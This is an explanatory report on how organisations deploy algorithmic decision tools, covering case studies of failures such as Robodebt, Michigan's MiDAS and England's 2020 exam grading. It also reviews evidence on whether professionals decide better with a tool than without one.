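# Professional standards for using algorithmic decision tools

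## What are algorithmic decision tools, and what do standards for their use cover?

An algorithmic decision tool is software that gives a score, flag, ranking or recommendation about a case that someone has to decide, such as a patient, a report of child neglect, a job application or a person awaiting trial. Standards for using these tools mostly cover who sees the output and when, what they may do with it, how the organisation checks that the arrangement works, what staff learn beforehand, and how staff keep the ability to judge a case on their own. Building an accurate model is a separate subject. The standards apply mainly to the organisation that uses the tool (the deployer), which is often not the one that built it.

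### Four kinds of output

Since August 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of suspected child neglect the county should investigate. The model draws on county records about everyone named in a report, including past contact with child protection, the courts and the jail, and produces a score from 1 to 20. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that the score estimates the risk that, if the county investigates, a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score more loosely as the likelihood of a child experiencing harm. A screener who confuses removal with harm will misread the score, because removal is an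 act of the child protection system and a child can be harmed without being removed.

Some tools return a simple flag. In 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, a language model checks the clinician's notes during the visit and returns a colour. According to OpenAI, which supplies the model, green means no concerns, yellow means moderate concerns that the clinician may open or leave, and red brings up a warning that the clinician must view before continuing. Clinicians do not have to follow the warning. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the system, for which experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

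Recruiters often work from a ranking of candidates. Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software, computes a match score from 0 to 5 in half-point steps, and its platform can list candidates by score. Each score rates the match between one person and one job, so it changes if the employer rewrites the job description.

The New York City Criminal Justice Agency gives the city's courts recommendations on pretrial release. It scores people before arraignment, the first court appearance after an arrest. Under its *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026), each person starts with 25 points and loses some for each of eight factors that applies. Someone with no phone number (3 points), a pending case (3) and less than three years at their last two addresses (2) ends with 17. Of people who scored 16 to 18 in the past, 72% returned for every required court date. The agency combines the score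 with the most serious charge and recommends release without bail, recommends against it, or advises the judge to consider all options.

These outputs convert easily into one another. Sorting scores makes a ranking, a cut-off turns a score into a flag, and a flag with an action attached is a recommendation. The software also varies. It may apply fixed rules, such as an alert for any blood result above a set value. It may also be a statistical model; New York's point deductions, for example, came from an analysis of 1.6 million cases. Eightfold built its model with machine learning. The Kenyan clinics use a language model, which can read free text. Agweyu and colleagues note that older rule-based tools had rigid logic and required heavy data entry. The type of software affects how people can check the output. A defence lawyer can recompute a score of 17 by hand and find the mistake in it.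 Nobody can recompute a language model's red alert this way, so the clinician can only judge whether the advice makes sense for the patient.

### The tool and the process around it

A decision process is the set of steps, people, time limits, rules and incentives that determine how a case is decided, and the tool is one part of it.

In Allegheny County, the model produces a score, and separate county rules govern how screeners use it. If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice in place of the number, the default becomes an investigation, and a supervisor must approve any exception. If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, the notice recommends against investigating, but the screener may do so without anyone's permission. Departing from a high score therefore takes more effort than departing from a low one, and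 the county could reverse that without changing the model.

Rules of this kind can matter as much as the model does. Before the tool was introduced, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving White children. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap then narrowed by about 3 percentage points, mostly among reports with the highest scores, where the default applies. They measured the combined effect of the score and the default, so their comparison cannot show how much the score alone would have changed the gap.

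Judges in New York City vary in how often they follow the same pretrial assessment. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. When the assessment recommended release without bail, judges granted it in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases. Among people with a nonviolent felony charge and a favourable recommendation, those in the Bronx were 1.8 times more likely to be granted release than those in Manhattan or Staten Island. Cases may differ between boroughs in ways that the assessment's eight factors miss. Even so, the tool's accuracy gives little idea of what judges decide.

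### When support becomes automation

In decision support, a person makes the decision after seeing the tool's output. A decision is automated if no person has real influence on the outcome, even if someone clicks to confirm it. The UK government's *Ethics, Transparency and Accountability Framework for Automated Decision-Making* makes much the same distinction between "solely automated" decisions and those in which the system assists human judgement.

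The distinction between supporting a decision and making one is clear in principle, but a process can shift from the first to the second without any change to the software. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, the software ranks them, and the recruiter has time to read only 40 applications. The recruiter decides about those 40, but the ranking alone eliminates the other 360, even though nobody explicitly chose to reject them.

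Eightfold, whose model ranks job candidates, says the model does not replace human decision making and that recruiters can view candidates in any order and hire anyone they choose. According to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026), a January 2026 class action alleges that the company discarded low-ranked candidates before a human saw their applications. Even if recruiters can open any application, they may leave most of them unopened. The suit is based on the US law on consumer reports, which requires disclosures to the people concerned.

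Habit can have the same effect as lack of time. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's output despite evidence that it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even where it is more accurate than one's own judgement. For *Decision-making in the Age of the Algorithm*, the innovation foundation Nesta interviewed frontline public sector staff in Britain and found that more than a third were ignoring their tool and very few deferred to it. Their training had strongly discouraged deference, but several expected it to grow once the novelty wore off. An organisation that wants to know whether its tool still only supports decisions therefore has to check how long reviewers spend on a case, what they see besides the output, and how often they override it. UK data protection law uses a similar test, which is whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement".

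### Thresholds, false alarms, misses and base rates

Most tools produce a score internally and flag a case when the score passes a threshold. A false alarm is a flag on a case that is not serious, and a miss is a serious case that the tool does not flag. The base rate is the share of all cases that are serious. For example, if 50 of 1,000 cases are serious and a tool flags 40 of them along with 95 others, the base rate is 5%, and the tool produces 10 misses and 95 false alarms.

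| | Serious | Not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Suppose a tool finds 80% of serious cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If 50 of 1,000 cases are serious, it flags 40 correctly and 95 wrongly, so only about 30% of its flags are right. If 200 of the 1,000 are serious, it flags 160 correctly and 80 wrongly, so two thirds are right. The share of correct flags depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of cases that are serious. A deployer whose cases differ from those on which the developer tested the tool can therefore get a very different share of correct flags from the same software.

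Overall accuracy is an even poorer guide. The tool in the table classifies 895 of 1,000 cases correctly, but a useless tool that never flagged anything would classify 950 correctly.

Collision warnings in cars have the same problem. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* argues that because collisions are so rare, even a sensitive alarm with a low false alarm rate will mostly go off when no collision is coming.

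A lower threshold would catch some of the 10 missed cases but add to the 95 false alarms, while a higher one would reduce false alarms but miss more cases. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed case does, how much harm a false alarm does to the person concerned, and how much staff time is available. Reviewing 135 flags at 20 minutes each takes 45 hours. A developer has no special standing to settle these questions, because they aren't technical.

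A perfect reviewer would reject 95 of the 135 flags in the table, so managers may see a high override rate because staff are doing their job. A reviewer who accepts every flag would be wrong 95 times.

### Where the ideas come from

Researchers have compared experts with formulas for nearly a century. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people on parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each person, such as age, offence and earlier convictions, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* and concluded that the statistical method generally did at least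 as well as informal judgement.

Later work has supported Meehl. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136 studies in health and human behaviour. The formula was more accurate in 64, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in 64. A method counted as more accurate only if it led by a sizeable margin, roughly the difference between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. In most of the studies, the clinicians had more information than the formula. This is strong evidence about how judgement compares with a formula, but it does not settle what happens when a professional sees the formula's output and then decides, which is how most organisations now use these tools.

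*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, discusses the work left to human operators after automation, mainly in process plant control rooms, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, a problem known as deskilling. If the organisation installed a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator also has no clear basis for judging its decisions, which Bainbridge called an "impossible task".

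Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to casework. A social worker has a file to read for each case, can usually take more than a few seconds, and may have heard the parent on the phone. Reviewers who have information that the model lacks can check its output against that information. But if they see only the model's inputs and output, they are in nearly the same position as the operator Bainbridge describes.

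In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms that much of this field still relies on. Use is when people who work with automation voluntarily turn it on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it. They said that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that these often arise because whoever set the threshold ignored the base rate. Abuse is when designers or managers introduce automation without due regard for its effect on people's performance, leaving people with only the tasks the machine doesn't do. They added that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. If so, an organisation whose staff rubber-stamp or ignore a tool should examine its own design choices before retraining them.

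### Four layers of standards

Law is the layer with the most force, because courts and enforcement agencies can fine an organisation, award damages or set a decision aside. But a law has to define what it covers, and the definition may depend on how an organisation uses a tool. New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144*, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires bias audits of hiring tools that issue a score, classification or recommendation and that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's implementing rules, an employer meets that test only if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score the same weight as other factors falls outside the law, even if it uses the same software as an employer that is covered.

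Regulators' guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law and what it considers good practice. The guidance usually isn't binding by itself, but the regulator's other powers give it force, because an organisation that ignored it will find it harder to defend itself in an investigation. Governments also issue guidance to their own staff. The UK government's seven-point framework, published in 2021 for civil servants from senior leaders to operational staff, carries no penalties of its own.

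Professional rules bind individuals. A medical council or bar association can warn, suspend or expel a member whose work falls short, regardless of the employer's policy. It has no such power over a software company, a recruiter outside any regulated profession, or the manager who decided how many cases each reviewer must complete in a day.

The organisation's own procedures cover that last decision. They set out who sees the output, when they see it, how much time they have and who must approve an exception. Managers can enforce these procedures through supervision and discipline, and sometimes through the software, as the Kenyan clinics do with a red alert that stays on the screen until the clinician has viewed it. The weakness of this layer is that the organisation enforces its own rules and can relax them when work piles up.

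The layers can also conflict. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the Kenyan clinicians could disregard the tool and remained responsible for every diagnosis. Their median consultation lasted 11 minutes. A professional body can hold a clinician to account for how carefully they weighed an alert in that time, but the employer sets the length of the appointment.

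## How do decision tools do harm when the process around them is badly designed?

Much of the detailed evidence on failed decision processes comes from governments, because inquiries, auditors and regulators can make them hand over records. It covers a scheme for recovering welfare debts in Australia, a fraud system for unemployment benefits in Michigan, a model for setting exam grades in England and a tool for prioritising immigration cases in the UK. In the first three cases, the output could take effect before anyone had looked at the individual case. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, says that a member of staff considers each of the immigration tool's recommendations, and the dispute is over how much easier it is to accept a recommendation than to reject it.

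### Robodebt

Australia pays most working-age benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. In 2015 the government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. At first, staff handled the cases manually. An automated version, the Online Compliance Intervention, followed in 2016, according to BTW Media.

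The scheme relied on income averaging. The software spread a person's income for a financial year evenly over that year and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving payments. Any shortfall in the reported income became the basis for a debt.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses the job, and claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging that income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation shows A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when the person earned nothing. Averaging works for people whose pay hardly varies, but many people claim benefits because their pay has stopped or dropped. Peter Whiteford, a professor who later analysed government data on the Robodebt scheme, spotted the problem in 2017 and recalls thinking "they can't possibly have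 done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the government removed staff checks from the Robodebt process so that it could carry out as many "compliance interventions" in a week as the department usually managed in a year. A staff member who asked for payslips would have found the mistake in minutes, but debts based on wrong data went out without review. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the royal commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in how the online system calculated debts and notified people of them.

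The government shifted the work of checking debts to the people who received the letters. According to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, the letters did not explain how the debt had arisen, so recipients couldn't tell whether it was wrong. To disprove it, they might need payslips from a job they had left five years earlier. They still had a formal right to a review, but the government no longer had to prove the debt before demanding the money.

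The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, an average of around A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts on averaged income alone until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the affected debts to zero. The commission reported in July 2023. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, summarises the commission's main findings that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the income calculation rules in the Social Security Act. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, also found dishonesty and collusion to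 hide the lack of a legal basis. Robodebt was therefore not purely a design failure, since some officials had reason to know about the problem and kept it quiet.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide who qualified for benefits and who had obtained them by fraud. Between late 2013 and mid-2015, it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency let the system issue fraud findings without staff review. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes innocent people facing fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The agency did not say until autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the system's findings.

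Published error rates for MiDAS range from nearly half to 93% because they cover different groups of cases. A state review of some of the 53,633 cases found that the system had been wrong in 93% of those it covered. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of fraud findings were upheld on appeal. Innocent people probably appeal more often than guilty ones, so that figure is a poor guide to all the findings. In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was reviewing about 28,000 cases from the same period, and by May it had reversed about 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

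A flag that is usually wrong may still be useful if an investigator weeds out the false alarms before the agency accuses anyone. Michigan mistakenly sent the accusations first and relied on appeals to catch the false alarms.

The agency removed the check before its decisions and also weakened the appeals that came after them. In April 2016 the state auditor found that during 2014 the agency had failed to give accused people adequate notice, which, according to Open Minds, kept them from appealing in time.

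### England's 2020 exam grades

In 2020 the government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. Schools instead submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved, and ranked the students in each subject. Dickens's *Ofqual predicts slightly better results this year* reported that the teachers' grades were about 12 percentage points higher than the previous year's results at A level, the exams that decide most university places, and about 9 points higher at GCSE, which students take at 16. The exam regulator, Ofqual, planned to use a statistical model to adjust these grades.

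*The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020), by the exam board Pearson, outlines how the model worked. The model began with the grades that a school's students had achieved in a subject from 2017 to 2019. It adjusted that distribution for differences in earlier attainment between those students and the 2020 group. Then it assigned the predicted grades to the 2020 students in the order the school had ranked them. If the prediction for a chemistry class was one A, four Bs and five Cs, the top-ranked student got the A and the second got a B, even if both deserved an A.

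Class size also mattered, because the model kept teachers' grades for the smallest groups. *Problems With 2020 Grades*, a critique from August 2020, points out that if those grades were generous, larger groups had to absorb the correction needed to meet the national distribution (Thornber, 2020). In one case it describes, the teachers wanted five grade 8s, the initial model allowed 4.4, and the final result was three.

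Ofqual knew that the model would work badly for some students and tried to identify them. It concluded in *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) that appeals after results day were essential because they allowed more evidence to be considered for those students. But universities act on A level results as soon as they come out, so a student who wins an appeal weeks later may already have lost a place. The process needed a way to review unusual cases before results day, but no check at that stage could change a student's grade on the basis of new evidence.

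Outsiders had little chance to find the problems in advance. Ofqual withheld the full details of the model until results day, partly because students might otherwise work out their grades early. Duong, in *How bad were Ofqual's grades*, objected that the regulator had also withheld its accuracy tests until then, although the public needed them to judge the policy. The worry about early results may have been a reason to withhold the final formulas, but it was a much weaker reason to withhold the error rates.

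On 17 August 2020, days after A level results came out, the authorities decided that students would receive the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. GCSE results had not yet come out, so the harm fell mainly on A level and AS students across the country, whose first results had come from the model. The common complaint that the model singled out poorer students has less support. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the adjustments were similar across socio-economic groups, and that at grades A and A* they were larger for better-off students. However, these averages can't show how the model treated an outstanding student at a school with weak past results.

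### The Home Office's immigration tool

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends which action an official should consider next. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* draws on training materials and other documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. Officials who reject a recommendation must explain why, while those who accept it need not. Officials also have less time to reverse a mistaken acceptance than a mistaken rejection.

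The extra effort of rejecting a recommendation may be small in each case and still add up. Suppose an official handles 80 recommendations a day and needs three minutes to explain each rejection. Rejecting a quarter of them adds an hour of work, which an official with a backlog can avoid by accepting everything.

The Home Office defended the tool to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said staff are encouraged to reject unsuitable recommendations and have no targets for how many they accept or reject. Accepting a recommendation does not start the action by itself, because staff must also enter it in the main casework system. The Home Office also said it checks a random sample of the data every year. It denied that IPIC recommends whether to grant an application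 or bail, but Privacy International interprets the training materials as covering bail conditions and deportations.

The ICO accepted the Home Office's account, but it was deciding whether the department could lawfully withhold parts of some documents, not whether the officials' review was meaningful under data protection law. The department's defence also leaves open whether rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it. Accepting can be quicker even when officials are free, and even encouraged, to reject a recommendation.

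This is the weakest evidence of harm among the cases. Privacy International documents a design that could push officials to accept recommendations, but it does not say how many people were affected, identify a wrongful removal or show how often officials reject recommendations.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attack killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data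 and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November 2026, so this account rests largely on what unnamed officials have told reporters.

### Process faults that recur

Six faults occur in more than one of these systems: the tool does not fit the decision, the input data is poor, reviewers have too little time, agreeing and disagreeing with the tool take unequal effort, there is no way to report errors back, and there is no working way to stop the system.

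Before the Minab strike, military staff may have been relying on a check that nobody had built. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cites officials who said some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which added a function for this after the strike, says finding such problems was not its responsibility. Both accounts can be true. Australia made a simpler error of the same kind when it used a yearly figure to work out what someone had earned in a fortnight.

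The data problems differed. According to Outlook India, an intelligence analyst had reported changes at the Minab site in 2019, but the warning went into a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Privacy International refers to thousands of cases in which immigration records had the wrong name, photograph or immigration status, and any rule applied to such records can pick out the wrong person. In Robodebt, by contrast, the income figures could be accurate and still produce a false debt, so an audit of data quality would not have caught the problem.

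Organizations often cut review time first, since saving staff time is a common reason for buying the tool. In earlier conflicts, staff could take hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped reduce much of that work to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the risk to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site. With more than 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, they would have had little time to review it anyway.

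Unequal effort is easiest to see on the Home Office's screens, but people outside the agencies faced it too. Robodebt could produce a debt with almost no work by the department, while the recipient had to reconstruct years of earnings. Under MiDAS, a person had to contest a fraud finding that had not been properly explained. An agency that counts only successful challenges as mistakes will underestimate how many it makes, because many people will give up or pay.

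Staff who find errors need a way to report them to someone who can correct them. Helios, a separate Home Office system, lacked one. After the department introduced it in October 2024 to handle watch lists at the border, staff could no longer correct records themselves. In the first ten days they sent 87 correction requests to a team that had no power to change the new records. Managers had also told staff to leave personal information out of error reports, so it was virtually impossible to tell which record needed correcting. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* says that inaccurate records led to people being wrongly held for extra checks. A temporary reporting system followed a year later. By March 2026 staff had used it to raise more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed around 5,000 incorrect records.

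People could complain about Robodebt, but their complaints did not fix it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts how people won cases at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members repeatedly rejected income averaging, while the scheme continued. A ruling could cancel one person's debt without changing the calculation for anyone else. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of a system that would "stay in place until the rules were changed" by a person. None of the bodies that might have forced such a change, including the ombudsman and the privacy regulator, succeeded in doing so.

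England's grading model lasted only days. Hundreds of thousands of students were waiting for results at the same time, and their schools could compare those results with the teachers' grades. Robodebt letters, by contrast, reached people separately, and each recipient could easily believe that the mistake was their own. The authorities in England were also able to stop using the model at once because they had the teachers' grades to replace it, although this brought back the generous marking that the model was supposed to remove. A welfare agency that has cut the staff who used to assess cases has no such replacement and will find stopping much harder.

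### Faults in the tools themselves

Income averaging was a fault in the Robodebt tool. Holmes called it "patently unreliable" as a way to determine entitlement without other evidence, in the preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. A reviewer who saw only the annual income and the calculated debt could have found the arithmetic correct and approved a debt that did not exist. With payslips, the reviewer could have worked out the real figure, but the average would then have served only as a reason to open the case. Reviewing the same calculation more carefully would not have made it lawful.

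The grading model had a limit that adding reviewers could not have removed. It used a school's past results and a rank order of its students to infer what each student would have scored in an exam that never took place. Earlier checks would have helped some obvious outliers, but for most students there was no correct grade on record for a reviewer to check against. Teachers had more information about each student, but they also had an incentive to be generous. Ofqual could have published the uncertainty, allowed more room for individual evidence or chosen another method altogether.

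MiDAS also produced bad fraud flags, but review could have prevented much of the harm in Michigan. The best evidence is that state staff later reviewed the cases and reversed thousands of accusations. The agency could have done this review before it accused anyone. The known complaint about IPIC is that the steps for accepting and rejecting recommendations are unequal. The Home Office could make them equal without changing the rules that select cases.

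In the Minab school strike, it is harder to separate the tool's failures from those of the process around it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people and old data rather than AI. If the software accurately displayed what the database held, it may have worked as Palantir intended. But reviewers with the same outdated information would also have had little reason to doubt the target, so a second reviewer's approval would probably not have saved the school. Someone needed to compare recent satellite images with older ones, which would have revealed the new walls and the separate entrance.

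## Do professionals decide better with a tool than without one?

On average, professionals decide better with a tool than without one, but the tool alone often does better than the two together. Many studies compare only staff who use the tool with staff who don't. An organisation needs that comparison when deciding whether to buy a tool, but to decide whether staff should keep the final decision, it has to compare staff who use the tool with the tool on its own.

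### Person, tool, and person with tool

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time working alone and 69% of the time when they could see a tool's predictions. The tool alone was right 73% of the time, so people would have done better still by copying all of its answers.

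The same experiment also had people classify pictures of birds, with the same interface and an equally accurate tool. People alone scored 81%, the tool alone scored 73%, and people with the tool scored 90%. To beat the tool, people have to reject its output mainly where it is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to reject the tool's output.

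A meta-analysis pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of the person alone, the tool alone and the two together. It combined results on different scales using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. On average, people with a tool did better than people without one by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the tool, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

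The average combines opposite results, like those for hotel reviews and birds. When people were better than the tool, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the tool was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. Showing people an explanation of the output, or the tool's confidence level, made no significant difference.

This standard is demanding, since an organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its tool is better. The results also varied enormously between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers doing tasks built by the researchers. A person judging a hotel review on a screen, for example, usually has only the text, which the tool has too. However, the search ended in mid-2023, and tools have improved a great deal since then, so there are probably more tasks now in which people make the result worse.

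### Recruiters and bankers

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The researchers paid the professionals according to how one of their chosen applicants had done.

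About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a tool that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest saw grades from a "fair" tool that ignored both. The researchers told both groups of tool users which kind they had, and warned those with the first tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Both groups followed their tool equally closely.

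Without a tool, professionals slightly favoured women. With the discriminatory tool, which strongly favoured men, they favoured men too. The fair tool removed the gender gap but not the preference based on nationality. Neither tool raised the professionals' earnings, although most would have earned significantly more by always following either one.

The professionals would have done better on earnings if they had let the tool choose. But letting the first tool make every decision would probably have increased discrimination, because the professionals followed it only some of the time. Whether a tool improves decisions therefore depends on which outcome is measured. The earnings result may also overstate the tools' benefit, since the researchers trained them on the applicant data from the same experiment and kept no separate set for testing.

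The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That conclusion is reasonable for this kind of oversight, in which reviewers had no more information about an applicant than the discriminatory tool had, and no rule for when to overrule it. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for such guidance and said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair.

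### Bail

Bail decisions are hard to study because, when a judge detains someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. A simple count of mistakes therefore leaves out everyone the judge was wrong to detain.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where cases went to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone with a risk score below a given level, so their cases give a good idea of how people detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released. To separate skill at predicting from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 83% with the lowest scores.

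The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Compared with the algorithm alone, their decisions raised the share of released people who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it did, and nearly 70% did worse than chance.

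The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. They used the information it had, such as prior arrests, much as their colleagues did, but they differed in how they used information it didn't have. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

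The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify those judges, even with hundreds of cases per judge on average, so a court could not reliably let only them override the algorithm. The result also depends on the assumption that judges considered only the risk of misconduct, as the law there required. A judge who secretly cared about something else would look unskilled.

Angelova and colleagues had no judges working without the algorithm, so their study cannot show whether it helped. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, allows a comparison of judges' decisions with and without a tool. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases from the trial. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that a person will miss court,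 commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The county turns these scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

Cases were randomly assigned to come with or without the assessment, so both groups should have contained the same share of people who would offend if released. If more of the people released in one group went on to offend, the judge must have missed more potential offenders in that group. With the assessment, the judge's agreement with the recommendation rose from about 70% of cases to about 76%, but the judge's error rate barely changed.

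No court decided cases by the assessment alone, so the researchers worked out the best and worst results that doing so could have produced. Even in the best case, following the assessment would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an older, openly available language model, and its decisions were also harsher than the judge's.

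The algorithm did better than most judges in one place but worse than the judge in Dane County. Dane County's threshold for recommending cash bail may explain part of the difference. In cases where the judge did not see the assessment, it would have recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time, while the judge imposed it about 25% of the time. A stricter threshold produces more unnecessary bail even if the tool ranks people by risk as well as the judge does, so the fault may lie in Dane County's rule for turning scores into recommendations rather than in the scores. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by holding the release rate fixed.

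The answer also depends on how bad each mistake is. For violent crime, the judge was clearly preferable to the tool even if an unnecessary bail order was only 0.35 times as bad as a wrongful release. For missed court dates, an unnecessary bail order had to be 1.63 times as bad for the judge to be clearly preferable. Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?* that an earlier analysis of the Dane County data covered only one judge, who may have been unusually good. Dyevre (2026), reviewing the literature in *Man and Machine*, concludes that the evidence across courts suggests such tools have so far changed pretrial and sentencing decisions modestly at most.

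### Child protection

The best evidence that professionals can add something to a tool comes from Grimon and Mills's own trial in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20, much like the one in Allegheny County. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children.

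Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The researchers also combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance but not how to combine them.

The teams achieved this by choosing different children with similar scores, without investigating more families or shifting towards children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, and the children the teams did not investigate later came to less harm. The teams may have chosen better because the score summed up the family's history, leaving them more time to think about the new report. When they had the score, they wrote more often in their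 notes about siblings, custody and recent changes. Almost all of the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the teams had noted uncertainty.

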